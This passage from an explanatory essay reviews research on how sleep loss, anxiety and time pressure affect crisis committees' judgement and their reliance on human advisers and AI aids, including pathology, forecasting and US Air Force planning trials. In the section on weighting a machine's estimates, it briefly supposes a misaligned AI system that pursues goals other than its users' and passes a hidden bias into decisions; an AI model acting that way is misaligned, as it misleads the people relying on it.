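Tired negotiators showed some sign of having compensated by trying harder. Halfmann also interviewed 22 German politicians, including federal ministers, about how they coped with negotiating through the night. The strategies they described may help, but people who have built a career on all-night talks are probably unusually good at them or mistakenly believe they are.

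These findings are a reason not to blame every bad late-night deal on exhaustion. Halfmann mentions one that is easy to blame on it. During the pandemic, German federal and state leaders agreed overnight on a strict Easter lockdown, then cancelled it a day after announcing it. But a pair that manages one negotiation by trying harder may not be able to do so every night for ten days.

### Do tired people know that they are impaired?

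Van Dongen's volunteers mostly did not notice how impaired they were. Their sleepiness ratings rose after the first short nights but then hardly changed, while their performance kept getting worse. The ratings also did not differ significantly between people who spent four hours in bed and those who spent six, although the four-hour group performed worse.

An earlier week-long experiment suggests that people notice the effects of sleep loss. They tended to report feeling worse a day before their performance dropped, and both their reports and their performance changed most in the first two and last two days. In the experiment by Lim, Bennett and Drummond, people also rated themselves much sleepier after a week of five-hour nights (5.0 on a nine-point scale) than when rested (2.6).

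The experiments may conflict less than they seem to. People can generally tell that they are sleepier than last week, but they seem to be worse at telling whether they have deteriorated further since yesterday, perhaps because they have come to see their current state as normal. They can also feel sleepy without knowing that their judgment is poor. A minister on the eighth day of a crisis may admit that he is exhausted and still be sure that he has read the latest cable correctly.

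If sleep loss also dulls people's reactions to their own errors, they lose one of the usual ways of noticing that their judgment is impaired. A committee would do better to judge impairment by how many hours its members have slept than by how they say they feel.

### Naps, caffeine and shifts

A few hours of sleep can restore speed before accuracy. In a 2026 trial, *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still responded too early, failed to hold back wrong responses and took in information more slowly on the harder task. These problems went away after eight hours in bed the following night. An adviser who has napped may therefore seem sharp to colleagues, who can notice quick answers more easily than errors, while still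 making mistakes.

Recovery from many short nights is slower. Banks and colleagues, in *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010), studied 159 adults, most of whom spent five nights with four hours in bed, followed by one recovery night of up to ten hours. According to *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, a longer recovery night improved people's ability to stay awake and the speed of their mental work, but sustained attention, mood and sleepiness did not follow the same pattern. One long night in bed may not be enough for a group that has been short of sleep all week.

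The grogginess President Johnson felt when the hotline call woke him is usually worse in people who have been sleeping too little, so a leader woken from a nap late in a crisis may need longer to recover than Johnson did.

Caffeine keeps people alert but does not necessarily improve their decisions. In a 2012 experiment, Killgore and colleagues gave sleep-deprived people caffeine, one of two prescription stimulants or a placebo. The drugs restored alertness, but people who took them chose no better on the Iowa Gambling Task than those given the placebo.

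Shift rotation addresses the cause, because two teams can take turns sleeping for eight hours. The evidence for it comes mainly from these recovery results, not from trials with crisis staffs. People on the night shift work when their bodies are preparing for sleep. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, people who had stayed up for 21 hours, until early morning, were sleepier, slower and less vigilant, whereas rested people stayed fairly steady through a normal 16-hour day. A night team that has slept well beforehand should avoid much of this, but it is difficult to sleep well during the day.

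Handing over also has a drawback, because the incoming team knows less about why its colleagues rejected an option or distrusted a source, and it may take a written summary at face value. A deputy can replace an intelligence officer at midnight fairly easily, but a president is much harder to replace and may be the only person attending every meeting.

### Young volunteers with nothing at stake

The average study in Lim and Dinges's meta-analysis had 21 participants, and most participants in this research are healthy and in their twenties or thirties. Researchers choose them carefully. For example, Lim, Bennett and Drummond excluded anyone who smoked, slept badly, drank a lot of coffee or alcohol, or had recently done shift work, which would rule out many cabinet ministers.

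It is not obvious whether experiments on students overstate or understate the effects of sleep loss on ministers. Ministers are older, and may be ill or taking medication, as Eden was in 1956. But they care far more about the outcome than a student who can win twelve dollars, and motivation seems to be part of why reasoning and negotiation hold up. They also have staff who can remind them how yesterday's decisions turned out, which would help because people short of sleep are bad at taking earlier results into account.

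People also differ greatly in how much sleep loss affects them, and these differences are fairly stable from one occasion to the next. Politics may favour people who can manage on little sleep, so cabinet members could be less affected than average. Relying on this would be risky, because people who believe they need little sleep are sometimes wrong.

Researchers keep volunteers awake in a safe laboratory, whereas leaders in a crisis lose sleep because they are working and afraid. Fear might keep leaders alert for the first night or two, or it might take up working memory that sleep loss has already reduced. Experiments that study tiredness and fear separately can't show which effect occurs on the tenth day of a crisis.

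## How tired or hurried people use advice and automated aids

In most experiments on sleep loss, volunteers used only their own judgment. A minister can also ask advisers or consult a computer system that offers a diagnosis or forecast. Sleep loss, fear or haste could make the minister rely more on such advice, or make it harder to tell good advice from bad. Researchers measure these two effects differently, and one can occur without the other.

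### Weight and discrimination

Psychologists often study advice by asking someone for an estimate, showing them another person's estimate and then asking again. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, receives advice that the distance is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. They have moved 50 of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. If they had moved away from the advice, to 350 km, the weight would be −0.5. Some researchers ignore the direction and would record 0.5 in both cases.

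People usually give advice too little weight. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally sensible, but people move only about 30 per cent of the way on average. So a tired person who gives advice more weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Discrimination is the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, counts rejecting right advice as a failure too. Suppose half of the advice a committee receives is right. Tiredness could change how it uses that advice in two ways:

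| Committee | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Follows advice overall | Discrimination (the gap) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rested | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| Tired, relies on advice more | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Tired, worse at telling good from bad | 50% | 30% | 40% | 20 points |

A tired committee that relies more on advice will accept twice as much wrong advice, even though it tells right advice from wrong as well as it does when rested. Whether this does harm depends on how often the source is right. If 80 out of 100 recommendations are right, the committee follows 16 more right ones and 4 more wrong ones than it would when rested. If only 20 are right, it follows 4 more right ones and 16 more wrong ones. A committee that has become worse at telling good advice from bad does worse with either source.

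People show automation bias when they follow a machine's advice instead of checking it. They may act on wrong output (a commission error) or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error). Experiments on tired and hurried people have mostly measured commission errors.

### Sleepless students and two advisers

Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, ran what they describe as the first experiment on whether sleep loss changes how people use advice. Of 96 students, 46 stayed awake for 24 hours without caffeine and 50 slept normally. Each student estimated the flight distances between 30 pairs of European cities, with no time limit. After each estimate, they saw the answer of one of two human advisers and could revise their own. They knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the same task and the other 52nd.

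| Measure | Rested | Sleepless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of advice, both advisers | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Weight of advice, adviser ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 (not significant) |
| Weight of advice, adviser ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Average error of first estimates | 46% | 52% |
| Average error after advice from the adviser ranked 7th | 24% | 23% |

The sleepless students gave advice more weight, and most of the increase went to the mediocre adviser. The gap between the two advisers' weights shrank from 0.25 to 0.19, so the students seem to have distinguished slightly less well between them.

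The extra weight that the sleepless students gave the mediocre adviser may have been reasonable, however. The adviser was off by 55 per cent on average, hardly worse than the students' own first estimates, and giving some weight to a person who is about as accurate as oneself makes sense because the two people's errors partly cancel out. The extra weight made no clear difference to accuracy. When the students revised their estimates after this adviser's advice, the average error fell by 5 percentage points for the sleepless students and 8 for the rested ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

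The sleepless students gained more from the good adviser than the rested ones did, and ended up just as accurate. Anyone who copied this adviser would have been off by only 16 per cent, so both groups would have done better to rely on the advice more.

Häusser and colleagues doubt that sleep loss made students misjudge the advisers, because the computer showed on every trial which adviser the estimate came from. They suggest that tired people either deliberately compensate for feeling less sure of themselves or are less able to resist influence. They did not measure confidence, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also expect a larger effect when an adviser recommends a course of action in person, as in a cabinet meeting, but they did not test this.

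### Anxiety and bad advice

Fear also increases the weight people give to advice. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments, most of which made people anxious in a way unrelated to the task. Brooks's dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), describes the experiments in detail.

In one experiment, 102 students guessed strangers' weights from photographs. They then watched either a clip of a climbing accident, meant to make them anxious, or a documentary about fish, and guessed again. Before the second round, 90 per cent of the anxious students asked to see another person's guesses, compared with 72 per cent of the calm ones. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the anxious students who asked for advice gave it a weight of 0.55 and the calm ones 0.39.

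Anxious people relied on advice more because they had less confidence in themselves. Anxiety also slowed their thinking on a separate test, but this did not explain why they used more advice. Anger made people more confident and less receptive to advice. Someone under strain may therefore rely on advisers or dismiss them, depending on whether anxiety or anger is stronger.

Another experiment tested whether anxious people can tell good advice from bad. After writing about either a frightening experience or an ordinary evening, 103 adults rated other people's estimates of the money in a jar of coins. Calm people rated reasonable estimates 5.4 out of 7 and badly inflated ones 3.9. Anxious people rated the reasonable estimates about as highly, at 5.6, but rated the inflated ones 5.3, and the gap between their two ratings was small enough to be chance. Brooks also reports that anxious people were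 worse at distinguishing between advisers with and without a conflict of interest.

Häusser's students knew each adviser's rank, so they did not have to judge the quality of the advice. People in the coin experiment had no such information, which makes it more like a crisis, where nobody ranks the sources in advance. But the experiment needs an independent replication, because Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other articles. Gino denies the misconduct.

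### Sleepless operators who checked more

In 2011, researchers in Berlin published an experiment in which tired people became more careful. They trained 32 engineering students for four hours to run a simulated life-support system, and tested them on another day. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, the students had to identify it and order the right repair. For part of each session, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and for half of the students it also carried out the repair once they approved it.

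Every student worked one session by day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions before giving a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second. Half the students encountered this error by day and half at night.

At night, students looked at 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it, compared with 92 per cent by day, and took about three seconds longer. Seven of the 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis by day, compared with only 1 of the 16 at night. If sleep had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 100.

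More complete checking probably explains the result. Among the students who encountered the error by day, those who caught it had checked every necessary reading, while those who followed it had checked 62 per cent on average. The comparison is flawed because the students who encountered the error by day had first used the aid while exhausted, and may have learned to depend on it then. That problem doesn't affect the figures for checking, since every student worked both by day and at night.

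The extra care at night had drawbacks. Students found the work more of an effort and were slower to respond to requests to confirm a communication link, a less important task. When the aid was no longer available, those whose aid had carried out the repairs also took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those whose aid had only offered diagnoses did not.

A follow-up suggests that willingness to check an automated aid isn't enough to prevent errors when the aid is wrong. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, tested 49 people on the same simulation at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon, without keeping anyone awake all night. The early group monitored the system more often and took more steps to confirm the diagnosis when the aid was wrong for the first time. But only 17 per cent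 of the repairs participants ordered for this fault were correct, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. For a later fault, when they had no aid, 66 per cent were correct.

The wrong diagnosis apparently misled people who could have done better on their own, although they had also gained a little experience by the later fault. They had trained on the simulation for 30 to 40 minutes rather than four hours, and may have looked at the right readings without understanding them.

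### Why the results differ

The distance experiment and the life-support experiment differ in several ways besides their results:

| | Flight distances | Life-support system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of advice | Human | Machine |
| Could people check it? | No | Yes, from the system's readings |
| What they knew about its quality | The adviser's exact rank | Reliable but not perfect |
| Explicit warning to check | No | Yes |
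| Other work at the same time | None | Two minor tasks |
| Main measure | Weight of advice | Checking, and following one wrong diagnosis |

The conflict comes partly from the measures. The aid in the life-support system was nearly always right, and students ordered the correct repair more than 98 per cent of the time with its help. They already followed almost all of its advice by day, so sleep loss could hardly have made them follow it more. The distance experiment had nothing like the single false diagnosis that students could catch in the life-support system. Sleep loss could make people give more weight to advice and also check it more when they can.

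The most important difference is probably whether people can check the advice. A student who feels tired and unsure how far Dublin is from Helsinki can't look it up and can compensate only by relying on the adviser, while an operator who feels equally unsure can look at another gauge. Both responses make sense for someone who knows they are tired. The anxiety experiments fit this explanation, because participants couldn't check a stranger's weight or the amount of money in a jar.

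Warnings matter less on their own. The Berlin researchers told all the students to check the aid's diagnoses, so the warning can't explain why they checked more at night than by day. It may have shown tired students where to direct their extra effort. But the warning didn't protect 7 of the 16 students who encountered the error by day, and a warning also didn't protect Clegg's participants.

A heavier workload could reverse the Berlin result. The researchers suspect that students checked more partly to stay awake, which would only happen when people have time to spare. Clegg and colleagues also had people do several tasks at once. Those working at five in the morning noticed a red warning light 64 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in the afternoon. This decline appeared only when another task was at its hardest, and people had considered watching for the light unimportant. A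 tired person with too much to do may stop checking the machine if they think of it as a minor task.

*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis (van Rossum, 2025), compared human and AI advice in an experiment with 74 people who judged patterns resembling QR codes. Participants with enough time tended to go against an AI adviser that was right only 60 per cent of the time. Time pressure weakened this tendency but did not make them rely more on an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good. In this small experiment, hurried people therefore seem to have distinguished better between good and poor advisers when the advisers were human. The experiment did not involve sleep loss, and neither of the sleep experiments compared human and machine advice.

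### Whether the advice comes before or after the person's own answer

Time pressure makes advice harder to check even when all the information is available. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles in which they used a list of rules and symptoms to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent. People could always check its advice against the information on the screen.

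In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a countdown for each one and some without. The countdown only created pressure, since people could still answer after it reached zero.

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior, AI advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| The same, AI advice shown after the person's own answer | 36% | 44% |
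| Accuracy, AI advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Seconds per puzzle, AI advice shown first | 76 | 41 |

When the AI's advice came first, time pressure made people considerably more likely to accept a bad recommendation. But the AI also protected them from most of the harm that time pressure did to people working alone. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal the rise in bad recommendations accepted.

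Part of the rise may have other causes, because the researchers counted every answer that matched a bad recommendation. A hurried person may choose the inferior medicine without help, since it treats some of the symptoms. An earlier experiment found no significant rise (51 to 56 per cent) when 159 people alternated between working with and without a countdown. After working with the countdown, people kept hurrying without it.

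People who accepted many bad recommendations in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles, their accuracy was 70 per cent when they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 55 per cent when the AI's advice came first.

Time pressure can also make people follow AI less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had before giving their own answer from the time they had afterwards to consider the AI's suggestion. The effect of the first period depended on the task, but people who had longer to consider the suggestion were more likely to follow it. By contrast, *From 911 to Hospital* describes people following advice less blindly when they have time to think after receiving it. Both findings could hold if extra time helps people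 accept good suggestions as well as reject bad ones, but the overall rate at which people follow suggestions isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Hurried people may keep whichever answer they already have, which would explain much of this. They would have too little time to reconsider the AI's advice if it came first, or their own answer if they had already given one. Two experiments in which people searched X-rays of luggage are consistent with this. When the aid's advice came before people's own inspection, time pressure harmed their performance as much as it did without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure harmed only the people who had no aid.

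### When relying on a machine helps

People may do better with a reliable automated aid when they are hurried, because they are more likely to follow its advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes research published by Rice and Keller in 2009 on people using a highly reliable aid. When they had enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better.

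The same tendency does harm when the aid is unreliable. In an experiment on finding targets with a simulated drone, people under time pressure depended more on the aid whether or not it was reliable, but they became no better at telling when to trust it. Their greater dependence improved the joint performance of person and machine when the aid was good and worsened it when the aid was poor.

Military planners behaved in a broadly similar way in a simulation by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in which participants matched missiles to missions. They used the automation more often when time was short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. This result doesn't show whether they would have accepted a bad plan, because people can ask a machine for help without accepting its answer.

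### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of the people in these experiments were students or crowdworkers. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, most of whom had experience relevant to the task. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown.

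The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they didn't. The weight they gave to the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a medically important threshold, 25 per cent tumour cells, to the wrong side with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7 per cent) in each condition, with and without time pressure. Time pressure led the experts to give the AI's advice more weight, but they did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often.

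The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice that could have misled them. The AI misled experts 38 times and led them to correct a wrong answer 29 times. It could still improve their average accuracy because most changes did not cross the threshold.

When experts followed the AI to the wrong side, their estimates were off by 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. With only 19 cases in each condition and large variation among them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

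The rise in weight also has a weakness, because the two estimates were made two weeks apart. Suppose an expert first says 40 per cent, ignores the AI's figure of 60, and says 50 the second time. The researchers' formula would give a weight of 0.5. Because it ignores direction, it would still give 0.25 if the expert had drifted away from the AI, to 30. Haste may make people's estimates more erratic, which would raise the measured weight even if nobody paid more attention to the AI.

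*Stuck on Suggestions*, the longer 2026 report on the same experiment, partly answers this objection. It estimates how closely the experts' final figures followed the AI's prediction and their own first estimates. The AI's prediction had almost as much influence as the expert's own estimate, and more under time pressure. Random drift is less likely to produce that pattern. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. However, those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so feeling confident doesn't show that someone is thinking independently.

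### Losing money and running out of time

High stakes and short deadlines often occur together in a crisis, but they may affect people differently. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The workers answered, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. For some reviews they also lost money for each mistake, and for others they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

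The AI was wrong about half of the reviews, so the researchers could measure two parts of discrimination separately: how often people with a wrong first answer changed it when the AI was right, and how often people with a right first answer kept it when the AI was wrong. A person who simply gives advice more weight will do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

When the AI explained its verdict, time pressure made people worse both at accepting good advice and at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. They became less able to tell good advice from bad, rather than more reliant on advice in general. Without explanations, time pressure had little effect on whether people accepted good advice, but made them less likely to keep a correct answer. These changes were not statistically significant, although the fall in overall accuracy was.

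One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." People took only about 20 seconds on average, so they left unused time that they could have spent checking.

The threat of losing money slowed people down instead. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The extra time may not have helped because the task was so difficult. In earlier research, people had judged such reviews correctly only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

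That difficulty may also explain why time pressure made these people abandon correct answers, even though the other experiments suggest that hurried people stick to what they already have. If they were only guessing, they had little reason to keep their first answers.

### Newer studies and a registered trial

The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on machines is mixed. Swaroop's first experiment found no significant rise in reliance, Rosbach's experts made no more automation-bias errors under time pressure, and Cao's participants followed the AI less when they had less time to consider it. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new way to measure reliance, overstates the evidence by calling it robust, citing the experiments by Swaroop, Rosbach, and Haduong and Smith.

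To test the new measure of reliance on AI, the researchers gave 40 people either one hour or four hours to build a web application using any AI tools they liked. They reason that a valid measure should show more reliance in the one-hour group. But if a higher score in that group is used to validate the measure, it can't also confirm that time pressure increases reliance, because validating the measure this way requires assuming that it does.

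*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) directly measured how well people tell correct AI predictions from wrong ones, though it did not vary time pressure. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that a fluent explanation can make a wrong prediction harder to spot, even for someone with plenty of time.

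The AI systems in the time-pressure experiments were also wrong far more often than a tool people had learned to trust would be. Swaroop's AI gave a bad recommendation 40 per cent of the time, and Haduong and Smith's was wrong half the time. People who see so many errors have good reason to stay alert. The Berlin experiment, in which students encountered one error after 36 correct diagnoses, is a better guide to how people respond to rare mistakes, but it set no strict deadline.

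In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky registered a trial called *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with and without an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Each correct answer earns 25 cents, and each mistake costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Many experiments combine looking at the AI's recommendation with adopting it, but this trial records them separately.

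The registry entry gives no results. The trial can show whether people use the AI differently when mistakes cost them more money. Despite its title, it can't show the effect of time pressure, because every group has the same time limit. Even at the highest penalty, someone who copied every recommendation would gain about 4 cents per picture on average, so a participant who rejects the AI for fear of losing money may also be making a mistake.

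## A machine adviser in a crisis that lasts for days

In the experiments on advice, people worked with an adviser or an automated aid for a session or two. A crisis committee might consult the same system many times over ten days, while its members fell further behind on sleep. The committee could then have good reason to rely on the system more, but the system's faults would also affect its decisions more.

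### How much weight a tired group should give the machine

Suppose the committee in the invented case of the occupied port needs to know how many hours remain before enemy reinforcements land. The members make one estimate and an AI system makes another. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the machine a weight of

w = (1/m²) / (1/m² + 1/h²)

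Here m is the machine's typical error and h is the humans', both measured as standard deviations. The formula gives the w that minimises the combination's expected squared error, w²m² + (1 − w)²h².

If the committee's and the machine's typical errors are both 10 hours, the machine's estimate should get a weight of 0.50. If lack of sleep raises the committee's error to 15 hours, that weight should rise to 0.69. A committee that relies more on the machine on the eighth day may therefore be judging its own condition correctly.

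Now suppose that the machine's estimates run 20 hours too long on average, and nobody knows it. The committee takes on this bias in proportion to the weight it gives the machine:

| Hours | Rested committee | Tired committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee's own typical error | 10 | 15 |
| Best weight on the machine, if it is unbiased | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Typical error of the joint estimate, no bias | 7.1 | 8.3 |
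| Bias passed into the joint estimate | 10 | 13.8 |
| Typical error of the joint estimate, with the bias | 12.2 | 16.2 |

With the hidden bias, both committees would have done better to ignore the machine. The tired one believes it has 13.8 hours more than it does. Asking again and averaging nine independent joint estimates would cut the random part of its error from 8.3 hours to 2.8, but would not reduce the 13.8-hour overestimate.

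The bias might come from old data, a designer's mistaken assumption, or a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something other than what its users want. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so a committee can follow the best available rule and still take on more of a faulty system's bias as its members tire.

A committee that suspects the machine is biased by about 20 hours, but doesn't know in which direction, should treat the bias as part of the machine's error. That raises m to about 22 hours and lowers the best weight on its estimate to 0.17 for the rested committee and 0.31 for the tired one. The tired committee should still give the machine nearly twice as much weight as the rested one.

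A rise in error from 10 to 15 hours is also large. In Häusser's experiment, one night without sleep raised students' average error by only about an eighth. The same proportional rise would put the committee's error at 11.3 hours and the machine's weight at 0.56. The effect on ministers after ten short nights could be larger or smaller.

The formula also assumes that the committee's errors are unrelated to the machine's, which is doubtful if both use the same intelligence reports. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the tired committee should give the machine's estimate a weight of 0.86, and the joint estimate would have a typical error of 9.8 hours, hardly better than the machine's 10. At a correlation of two-thirds, the best weight is 1, so the committee's estimate adds nothing. Tired members who read the machine's estimate before making their own will probably raise the correlation.

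One way to find a bias in the machine's estimates is to have a clerk compare them with what happened. A bias of 20 hours should be obvious after three or four cases, but a bias of 5 hours would take about sixteen, and a crisis may not include that many. The method also works only for predictions. If the committee follows the machine's recommendation to impose a blockade, nobody learns how talks would have gone.

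### What "does not tire" leaves out

Software doesn't need sleep, but it can still give different answers when asked the same question again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reading a neon sign. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

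The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try and met the stricter standard for 92.4 per cent of the groups. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent on that standard, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6 per cent. These figures probably overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human raters, who had no time limit, got 90.8 per cent of the starting questions right.

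About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. A committee can discover an unstable answer by asking again, but if the model repeats a wrong answer, a tired committee may take the repetition as confirmation.

Consulting a different model is less of a safeguard than it seems, because two models that agree may share a mistake. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while almost all of them answered the other three correctly.

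Humans and models seem to differ more from each other. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in images, where the models were weak. The comparison is rough because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail. It still supports combining human and machine judgement, since the formula gives better results when the sources make different mistakes.

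Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering, and a user in a hurry may choose less. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest setting to a low one, its score on the stricter standard fell by 18 to 20 percentage points. The score of Google's Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. A tired aide who picks the quick setting may therefore get less accurate answers without knowing it.

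The models also gave no warning with most of their wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the cases they failed, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even an expression of doubt may not help a committee much.

The models in this test answered single questions without tools. A system used in a crisis would have a harder job because it would work from a file that grew every day and included its own earlier summaries. If it misread a cable on the second day, the error could affect its answers on the ninth. The aides who choose which reports go into the file also get tired, so the information in it can get worse even if the software works as well as before.

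### Forecasts that rival the professionals'

Metaculus, a forecasting site, directly compares teams of AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

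The professionals still did better as individuals, and four of the ten beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. A government that bought an average system would not get the performance of the best ones.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test. However, the superforecasters in this comparison, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had made their forecasts in 2024.

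Some of the evidence concerns international politics. The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, has included questions such as whether the United States would attack Iran (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup that August. He works with a company that builds such systems, but the standings are public.

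If AI matches rested professional forecasters, it probably does better than most ministers, who do not forecast for a living. On a question such as whether an ally will close its ports by Friday, a decision group could reasonably give a good system's forecast half the weight or more even on the first day, before anyone is tired.

There are good reasons to give the system's forecasts less weight in a secret crisis. Advisers may have intelligence that the system has not seen, and an opponent may plant false signals for it to find. A forecast is also limited to the question that somebody has already framed. It can give the chance that blockading a port will start a war, but it doesn't show whether the port is worth that risk.

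### The Air Force's trials of machine-made options

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in which AI tools helped officers plan air operations. It called them DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The second and third show how many options such tools can produce and how hard it is to judge their quality.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan operations with several linked steps |
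| Human staff | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of options usable |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute; 97% usable for the best tool |

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the AI tools in DASH-2 were about as accurate as people, although developers had built them in only two weeks. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the tools' plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. He expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. Both accounts can be true if the human plans were also often flawed.

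Checking the machines' solutions could take up all the time the machines save. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. For one tool in the trial, 70 per cent of solutions were valid. At that rate, 90 of every 300 solutions would be unusable, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them.

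The results of DASH-3 look much better. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven development teams. Henley's official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. However, the headline comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance, and Henley does not explain who judged whether an option was usable. The scenario was also unlike the Air Force's usual training (Breaking Defense, 2026), which may help explain why people managed only 48 per cent.

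DASH-3 also can't show that the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. The simulation did not fully model weather, so the organisers announced events such as airfield closures themselves.

A tired staff could still miss the errors of a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, about a quarter of its ten-option lists would contain at least one unusable option. A staff that had seen several clean lists would have little reason to expect one. Some of the Berlin students followed a rare wrong diagnosis even after an explicit warning to check.

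Operators' trust in the tools rose during DASH-3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the team "a solid starting point to build from". Building on such outputs is sensible if the operator then finds the missing 20 per cent. The trials did not test whether operators could still do this after a week of little sleep, and they concerned air battles rather than cabinet decisions.

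### Whether a longer list widens the choice

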